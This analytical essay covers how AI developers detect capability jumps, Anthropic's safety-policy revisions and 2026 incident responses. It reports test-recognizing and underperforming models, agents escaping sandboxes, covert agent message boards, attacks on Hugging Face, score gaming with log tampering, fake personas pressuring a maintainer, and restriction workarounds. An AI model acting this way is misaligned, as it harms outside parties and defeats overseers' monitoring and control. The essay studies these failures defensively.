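Before a laboratory can update a model's safety case, it has to notice that the case no longer covers the model's abilities. Most developers' safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments for this, under which the developer must apply stronger safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

The developer first names the ability and the safeguards it calls for. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for it include filters on dangerous requests and protection against model theft. Staff then test each new model. An older edition of the policy set out a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment of the model, then an assessment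 of the safeguards. Depending on the results, the company would either continue or restrict the model's deployment and further scaling.

The rule lets a developer put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, and agree on the terms before a launch depends on them. But it works only if a test can show that a model is still below the threshold and the result comes early enough to act on, and a capability jump can undermine both conditions.

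### Tests that models have outgrown

If one model solves 97 of 100 hacking problems and the next solves 99, the newer model may be slightly better or ten times as capable. Testers call such a test saturated, though Woods uses the word differently. A model that fails a hard test probably lacks the ability, provided it was trying, but passing shows only the minimum it can do. So a saturated test can't support the claim that a model is safely below a threshold.

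METR's tasks reached this point in early 2026. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so in January it introduced a larger set with longer ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the new set as nearly saturated. This is why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. Cotra explains that the set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long those would take a person.

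Near the ceiling, results also depend more on the analyst's choices. In a March note, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

METR added even longer tasks during the year, but Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks, so comparisons with those people give little idea of how much more the models could do.

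METR also had trouble with the follow-up to its randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers in their ordinary work. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. The follow-up therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most, and probably understated the speedup. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made the time they spent on any one task hard to interpret.

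Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than test tasks, so the two kinds of figure may measure different things. But a developer that set a threshold in hours would cross it at very different times depending on which measure it used.

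### Models that recognize a test

According to METR, AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. This mainly undermines tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage its users' work. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, in which case a low score would not show that it was below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These two problems could easily occur together. A new model that was much better at recognizing tests would produce reassuring results, which its testers might take as good news.

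METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes of a model's internal activity and monitors that read its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Monitors may become less dependable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

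Testing a model in many realistic simulations may give it more reason to discount evidence that a situation is real. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had made that mistake.

### Between yes and no

In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than textbook knowledge.

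Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outside review has the same problem. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic's documentation for its next top model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November.

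Even when a threshold is numerical, it can be unclear whether it has been met. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met if the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally amount to a 9-fold scale-up each year, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

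In August, Anthropic reported that the speedup was less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

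*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment put the speedup at roughly 2, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. That interval is too wide to show whether the company's speedup is above or below 2. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

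On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Acting on a forecast gains time, but Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models, so outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

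### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI.

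Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models would be like. It also hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone.

Part of the plan worked. To meet the third level's standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and in May 2025 it activated that level's safeguards. It also revised the policy repeatedly:

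| Date and version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Replaced preset tests with a general case that a model is far enough from each threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 (2.1) | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 (2.2) | Stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
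| February 2026 (3.0) | Dropped the pause commitment; turned many stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 (3.1 and 3.2) | Clarified the new AI research threshold; stated that the company may still choose to pause; let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews |
| May 2026 (3.3) | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
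| July 2026 (3.4) | Revised the AI research threshold again; required the company to disclose when it redacts a public risk report |

Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, even if developers scaled it up sixfold. In 2024, the company replaced this fixed buffer with informal estimates. In its running log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. The change was one of the less noticed that year, but it matters most for capability surprises because the buffer would have absorbed some of a sudden jump.

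Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. This was reasonable when models improved more slowly, but at the latest pace METR has measured, the length of tasks models can complete goes through more than one and a half doublings in six months.

The rewrite in February 2026 went much further. Besides the ambiguity of its thresholds, Anthropic cited slow government action and safeguards it could not achieve alone. RAND, a research organization, had described the strictest security standard in its own scheme as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that pausing while less careful developers kept going could make the world less safe.

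The old rule also created a bad incentive, as Williams and Freund explain. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing third-level protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. Instead of listing fixed safeguards for future models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

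Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. But it would rarely have such evidence, because its competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

### Adaptation or erosion

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They argue that admitting real constraints is better than retaining a commitment the company would not follow. The old promise was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

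Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies the release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

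Both readings are plausible, but the timing of a change can help show which is right. A developer that relaxes a rule while its models are far from the threshold has less to gain than one that waits until they are close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower AI research threshold, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. This looks like erosion, although Anthropic had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models because it no longer wanted to rely on those assessments alone.

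Outsiders can also ask what replaced a promise and who can check the replacement. The risk reports are easier to check than the roadmap. METR's review of the August report exposed a disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, while the roadmap depends more on the company's own grading. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters, almost three months ahead of the target date. Anthropic judged this by comparing its automated system with the results of its public bounty program. It could have met the goal early because it did good work or because the target was easy, and outsiders might learn more from whether it sets a harder one next.

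A third check is whether the policy ever makes the company give up something it wants. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which probably cost it sales. The pause is strong evidence against the view that it had given up on restraint. But the measures it had planned for crossing the AI research threshold did not include a pause, so the decision shows that its leaders were willing to hold back but doesn't show that the written policy would make them do so.

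Based on this record, Anthropic has weakened its promises for future models without lowering its existing safeguards much. The new policy may also have made it easier for the company to be honest, since in November it declared that it had met a threshold, a declaration the old rules would have discouraged. That declaration is less impressive if meeting a threshold no longer has serious consequences. A better test will come when Anthropic wants to release a model but can't make the strong argument that it recommends to others.

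### When safeguards arrive too late

A developer that keeps every promise can still be late, because safeguards take time to build. In a simplified example, a model is two doublings of its time horizon away from a threshold, and each doubling takes 3.6 months. The developer has 7.2 months, so safeguards that take six months are ready with 1.2 months to spare. If a sudden gain of one doubling comes early in the work, the total time available falls to 3.6 months, and the safeguards are 2.4 months late.

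| Situation | Months from start of work to threshold | Safeguards that take six months are |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings away, no surprise | 7.2 | 1.2 months early |
| Two doublings away, sudden gain of one | 3.6 | 2.4 months late |
| Same gain at the older pace of seven months per doubling | 7 | 1 month early |
| Same gain at the current pace, but work began three doublings away | 7.2 | 1.2 months early |

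The same jump would have been harmless at the older pace. At the current pace, the laboratory has to start building when the threshold is still three doublings away, so it must spend money guarding against a danger its models are still far from posing. A steady speedup can do as much harm as a jump. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the laboratory would have only 3.6 months for two doublings.

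The example simplifies by assuming that danger grows with the length of tasks a model can do, when the ability to make a weapon might depend on something else entirely. It also treats every doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular.

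The laboratory also can't be sure how far away the threshold is. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. If the threshold is a fixed task length, that equals 1.3 to 2 months of progress at the current pace, more than the 1.2 months the original plan had to spare. So the plan could fail without any jump in capability, depending on whether failed attempts are counted.

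### Signs of a limit and default actions

An overseer can often tell that its tests are nearing their limit before it knows how capable the model is. Error ranges widen, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, and small corrections start to change the results. Each new set of tasks stays useful for less time than the one before. Measures that used to agree begin to diverge. Staff may also keep rewriting the definition of a threshold as models approach it. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in February, April and July 2026, and acknowledged in its July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

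These signs mean that the overseer is losing its ability to detect danger, though none of them proves that a model is dangerous. An evaluator could track them routinely by recording, for example, how many months each test remained useful and how often reviewers reached different conclusions from the same results. If tests that used to last a year now lasted four months, the evaluator would need to start building each replacement before the current test was in use.

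Some results will remain unclear anyway, so the developer needs a default action that takes effect without another debate. Anthropic has applied the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This is sensible when the safeguards exist and are affordable, as they were at its third level. It doesn't help at higher levels, where nobody yet knows how to build some of the safeguards.

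When tests give no clear answer, the default has to restrict the model itself. Suppose a laboratory gives its evaluators four weeks to decide whether a model can attack power grids. If they still disagree by then, the laboratory limits the model to customers whose identity it has checked and blocks the model from connecting to outside networks. If they still disagree after eight weeks, the laboratory treats the threshold as crossed. It can lift the restrictions only on new evidence, so managers can't end them by waiting for the evaluators to give up.

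The first restrictions should be light enough to keep in place for months, because the uncertainty may last that long. If every unclear result stopped a launch, managers would press evaluators to call weak evidence conclusive, or rewrite the default. A milder restriction would meet less resistance but give less protection if the model was dangerous.

Anthropic's November pause is a much stronger action of this kind. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers withhold it at signs of trouble, by choice or because they must. But a pause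 on general release does not by itself limit how a company uses its models internally. The threshold that Anthropic had just declared met is for AI that speeds up its own research, so a default action for that danger would have to restrict internal use as well.

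## Turning a warning into a stop, and a stop into a restart

A default action begins with a warning. Somebody has to notice the warning, understand it and have the authority to stop the work. The organization then needs a fallback mode, a restricted way of operating prepared in advance, and conditions for returning to normal. OpenAI had trouble at almost every step in the summer of 2026 and later described the problems in unusual detail.

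### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI measures hacking ability partly with ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The tests run in an environment that is supposed to be isolated. OpenAI switches off some of the safeguards it gives its public models, because they would hide what a model can do. In July, agents got out of this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the signs back to the spring:

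| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a makeshift message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Left the shared software service behind both running |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | Traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and agents had taken control of it | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
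| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the known flaw blocked | Resumed hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Evidence that OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The same evidence | Disclosed the incident publicly |

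Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

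The monitoring tool raised a warning on 27 June. Staff traced it to the right test and saw that the test's agents were using the shared service to leave each other messages. But a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff may have thought that finding the source explained the activity. In fact, agents had taken control of the service the day before.

One team had seen agents using the message board in May, and the on-call staff learned of it in June. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board and did not understand why communication between agents mattered. Woods's point that every position in a network gives only a partial view also applies within a single company.

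The tests stopped only because agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Engineers trying to restore it noticed strange accounts. If the agents had used the service less, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the takeover.

Staff then responded well by ordinary security standards. They preserved the evidence, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which were about to resume work. Some ran on an unreleased research model that could reach the message board and the internet while OpenAI was training it. Staff had rebuilt the service without changing the model, and the agents soon found a new way to leave messages.

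An earlier stop might not have protected Hugging Face. If staff had ended the test on 27 June and investigated as thoroughly as they did on 5 July, they would have found the takeover eight days sooner, but they might then have made the same repair and restarted just as quickly. The restart looks like a worse decision than letting the test continue after the June alert, because that alert was ambiguous, while by the time of the restart OpenAI had proof of a serious compromise. To judge the on-call staff fairly, outsiders would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

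### An hour at the AI Security Institute

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorized actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

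On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

The institute reacted much faster than OpenAI, but its warning was easier to interpret. Its staff could see malicious code on a public website, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen odd traffic inside their own network. The institute's staff also knew what had recently happened at OpenAI. Even so, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the institute missed it for three days because its monitoring looked for general security problems and did not follow tests as they ran.

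The institute had earlier given agents open internet access because real attackers have it, and had judged the risk acceptable with older models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as the models improved, and this was its most important mistake. An evaluator could guard against this by granting such permissions only for named models, so that each new model starts without internet access until someone approves it.

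In August, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations in real time, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had finished the first phase of this work, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

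This took about two months, compared with two days at OpenAI in July. A long pause is a particular problem for an evaluator because it can't warn anyone about models it isn't testing. During those weeks OpenAI was preparing Astra, then its next flagship model. OpenAI committed to slowing Astra's release over hacking concerns, possibly the first time a leading laboratory had done so with one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A government would especially want its own institute to test such a model.

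### Who may stop the work

OpenAI has since changed its rules on stopping. AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff of a concern within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody responded.

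The on-call staff in June looked for a reason to stop and did not find a good enough one. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety case does, so the staff would have needed a conclusive reason to carry on. Knowing that the traffic came from a hacking test would not have been enough, because that explained its source without showing that it was harmless.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a return to normal. It would make sense to let any one of the people paged stop a test, because a laboratory can usually undo an unnecessary stop within hours but can't undo what an agent has done on somebody else's servers. Restarting the test should require approval from several people, including at least one whose own deadlines don't depend on the restart.

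Taking half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to decide may still be too slow. On 11 July, agents were sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after their first successful attack on the company's servers. For actions as clear-cut as an unauthorized connection to an outside company, the software could stop the agent immediately, and people could then decide whether to let it continue.

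OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how much warning the team would get in future incidents, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying this case. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so more time would not have helped unless somebody had used it.

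The monitors also have weaknesses. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the two may share a blind spot. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The controls that stop a test should therefore run on separate systems that the agents can't reach, even through a service they share with other software.

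When one organization tests another's model, each may assume the other is watching. Another incident occurred on 29 July, while the security company Irregular was involved in evaluating an OpenAI model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI then promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test should stop. A written agreement could let either side stop the test without the other's consent.

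### What false alarms cost

A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will pause a lot of harmless work. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, or about 300 a month. If it also catches one real incident a month, dismissing every alert would be right more than 99% of the time, and staff might easily get into the habit.

Whether they should stop a run every time depends on the price of a stop. If the real incident would cost $5 million and a stop would prevent it, then stopping for all 301 alerts is worthwhile as long as:

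cost of one stop < $5,000,000 / 301, or about $16,600

A cautious rule is affordable only if most stops are narrow. Halting one run for an afternoon might cost $1,000, or about $300,000 a month if there are 300 stops. Halting the laboratory's entire hacking program might cost $100,000 each time, or about $30 million a month, and managers would be right to refuse.

But stopping a single run can miss a problem that involves other runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, found about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, around 700 of which took part in the attack. Ending one run would have left its agents' posts on the board, where the other agents could still use them. A laboratory could instead halt the flagged run and every run that shares a service with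 it, then resume those that show no sign of contact with the flagged run. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation, which would make this easier.

The $5 million is the least certain number in the example. If the incident could be a catastrophe, almost any stop would be worth its price, but a laboratory that reasoned this way about every alert would never finish a test. Staff time may also run out before money does. If there are ten false alarms a day and each takes two people half an hour to check, the checks use ten hours of skilled work a day. If a new model behaved so unusually that the monitor flagged five times as many harmless runs, the checks would use fifty hours a day. A capability jump could therefore overwhelm the response team even if the new model never did anything dangerous.

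### Fallback modes between running and stopping

Staff will find it easier to stop if they can switch to something useful instead. Anthropic's recent decisions include three such fallback modes, each restricting something different.

In October 2026, Anthropic withdrew one permission from its testing. Over the summer, it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

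Anthropic reported further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

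Tests that don't need the internet can continue under such a suspension, but they are less realistic and may underestimate what a model could do with an attacker's usual tools. A rule against internet access would not have helped by itself in the four summer incidents, because the models were connected by mistake. Someone also needs to check regularly that the internet can't be reached from inside the test environment by trying to connect.

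In April, Anthropic used restricted release as a fallback for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called too dangerous to release publicly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Giving the model only to selected organizations let some defenders secure their software early. A developer can also withdraw a model far more easily from a few known customers than from the general public.

But defenders outside the chosen group lose out. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with Astra and restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

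Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June, with restrictions on individual requests. The model belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, which is graceful degradation on a small scale. A security engineer whose harmless question triggers the filter gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal. Because a false alarm does so little harm, Anthropic can make the filter more cautious.

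Routing fails if the filter doesn't recognize a dangerous request, for example because an attacker has split it into innocent-looking parts. The weaker model must also be safe for the requests it receives, so a company can't automatically use last year's best model. Keeping a weaker model ready also helps if a government orders the company to withdraw the stronger one, as the US government did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June.

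### Why keeping a model internal is not enough

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

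The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this objection. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and some of the agents could reason about a problem for far longer than any customer's agent could. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. In that test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

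OpenAI may not be unusual in this respect. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that safeguards for internal use have often been missing.

Withholding a model stops the public from misusing it, but doesn't affect what the model might do by itself on the company's network, where it may have fewer filters and more valuable systems within reach. A restricted release has the same limitation. Restricting Mythos Preview was a sensible response to the danger that criminals would use it, but a restricted release would not have contained OpenAI's research prototype.

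Internal use therefore needs its own fallback mode. A laboratory could leave its public safeguards on by default, even for its own staff, and treat any test that needs them off as an exception with a named owner, stronger isolation and an end date. Such exceptions will always be necessary, because testers have to find out what a model can do without its filters. OpenAI has moved in this direction with Astra by pausing internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and starting to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

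Stopping internal use can also take days. OpenAI halted ExploitGym on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of research models had shut down. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since identified. An up-to-date list of every version and where it was running would probably have saved several days.

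### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's second restart was much more gradual than its first. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold in the meantime, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. It also decided case by case which work with the affected models could resume, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests.

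The events of July suggest that such requirements need to cover more than repairing the flaw that agents used, because agents that have found one way out may look for another. The laboratory also has to find what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had stored in the shared service to regain control of it. The laboratory must also decide what to do with any model it trained while the controls were broken, since that model may have learned to rely on the gap.

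Before reconnecting a repaired environment to real systems, staff could let the same agents attack it under close watch. If the agents got out again, the laboratory would find out with much less harm than OpenAI did in July. But if they didn't get out, that would be weaker evidence, because they might have recognized the test or needed more time.

Conditions for the model's behavior are much harder to set. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable models would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on safety tests. Outsiders can't yet check whether a model would still look for a route to the internet, but they can check whether its test environment has one. The restart should therefore depend mainly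 on containment. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute similarly concluded that good containment should not rely on a model to respect its limits.

In August, the institute published the three changes it had to make before resuming work. Publishing them before it knew how long they would take made it harder to lower the standard later without anyone noticing. But the institute itself judged whether it had met them. An organization that wanted more credibility could ask an outsider to confirm each change before work resumed, if it could find someone qualified who could start quickly.

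### Who investigates

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of what had gone wrong. The investigators made a two-day visit to the company's premises at the end of July, followed by two more in August (METR, 2026). OpenAI arranged the last visit to supply a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators noted gaps in their evidence. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research did the work over six days, and nothing required OpenAI to give them access or to publish as much as it did.

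Their findings changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass those answers off as legitimate. The agents also put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their own actions. Keeping solutions off the internet might deter agents from searching for answers, but it would do little to stop them from hiding how they got them. If METR and Redwood are right, OpenAI would need to find out whether its training had rewarded concealment.

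However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the signs in May, the advice on 27 June and the shutdown on 5 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source on its most important organizational decisions. By contrast, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia examined NASA's management as well as the foam that struck the wing.

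METR wants companies to log incidents routinely and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR's review of internal AI agents at four companies, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

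Most of the questions METR proposes are about the models, including what drove the misbehavior and whether it came from particular training runs. An investigation of the June decision would also need to ask the on-call staff what they thought the alert meant, whom they could have called, and what they expected to happen to them if they stopped a test unnecessarily.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts. A laboratory could restart in matching stages, resuming small-scale work once investigators had established what happened, but delaying the largest training runs until investigators could explain why.

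Independent investigators will be hard to find because so few groups have the necessary skills. In October, the AI Security Institute published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behavior, and it has said that it intends to work with METR on an outside review. But METR already works with the institute, as it does with OpenAI and Anthropic. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power, which gives outsiders reason to want some distance between investigator and subject. An investigator can at least publish its terms, including who chose the dates it covered and which records it asked for but did not get.

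## Reserves, outside help and rehearsal

An organization that starts looking for extra people after a surprise will usually get them too late, as the San Francisco Fed did when it waited three months for approval to hire more bank supervisors. An AI laboratory or evaluator can shorten the wait by keeping resources in reserve and arranging outside help in advance, but it needs to test both before relying on them.

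### What a laboratory can hold back

The times below are rough estimates for a laboratory that has prepared well.

| Reserve | How to call it up | Time until it helps | Cost when unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people who normally do other work | Managers release them from duties chosen beforehand | Days | Training time each year |
| Computing power for safety tests | Software suspends other jobs | Minutes to hours | Small if other jobs can borrow it, otherwise the full price |
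| Slack in release dates | An executive moves the launch | Immediate | Lost sales and a smaller lead over rivals |
| Safeguards built before a rule requires them | Staff switch them on | Hours to days | Development, then upkeep as models change |

Keeping trained people in reserve takes little staff time. If a laboratory trained 20 engineers to run tests for dangerous abilities, and each practiced for two weeks a year, the training would take 40 weeks of work a year, a little less than one full-time job. But a surprising new model would also create other work for those engineers. The product team would want them for the launch, and the security team might have put them on its own emergency list. The laboratory could check for this by merging the teams' emergency lists and counting each person once.

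Computing power is the easiest reserve to lend out, because training jobs that can pause and resume can use the machines until the safety team needs them. But the team must be able to interrupt those jobs without asking permission, or it will have to negotiate for computers during an emergency.

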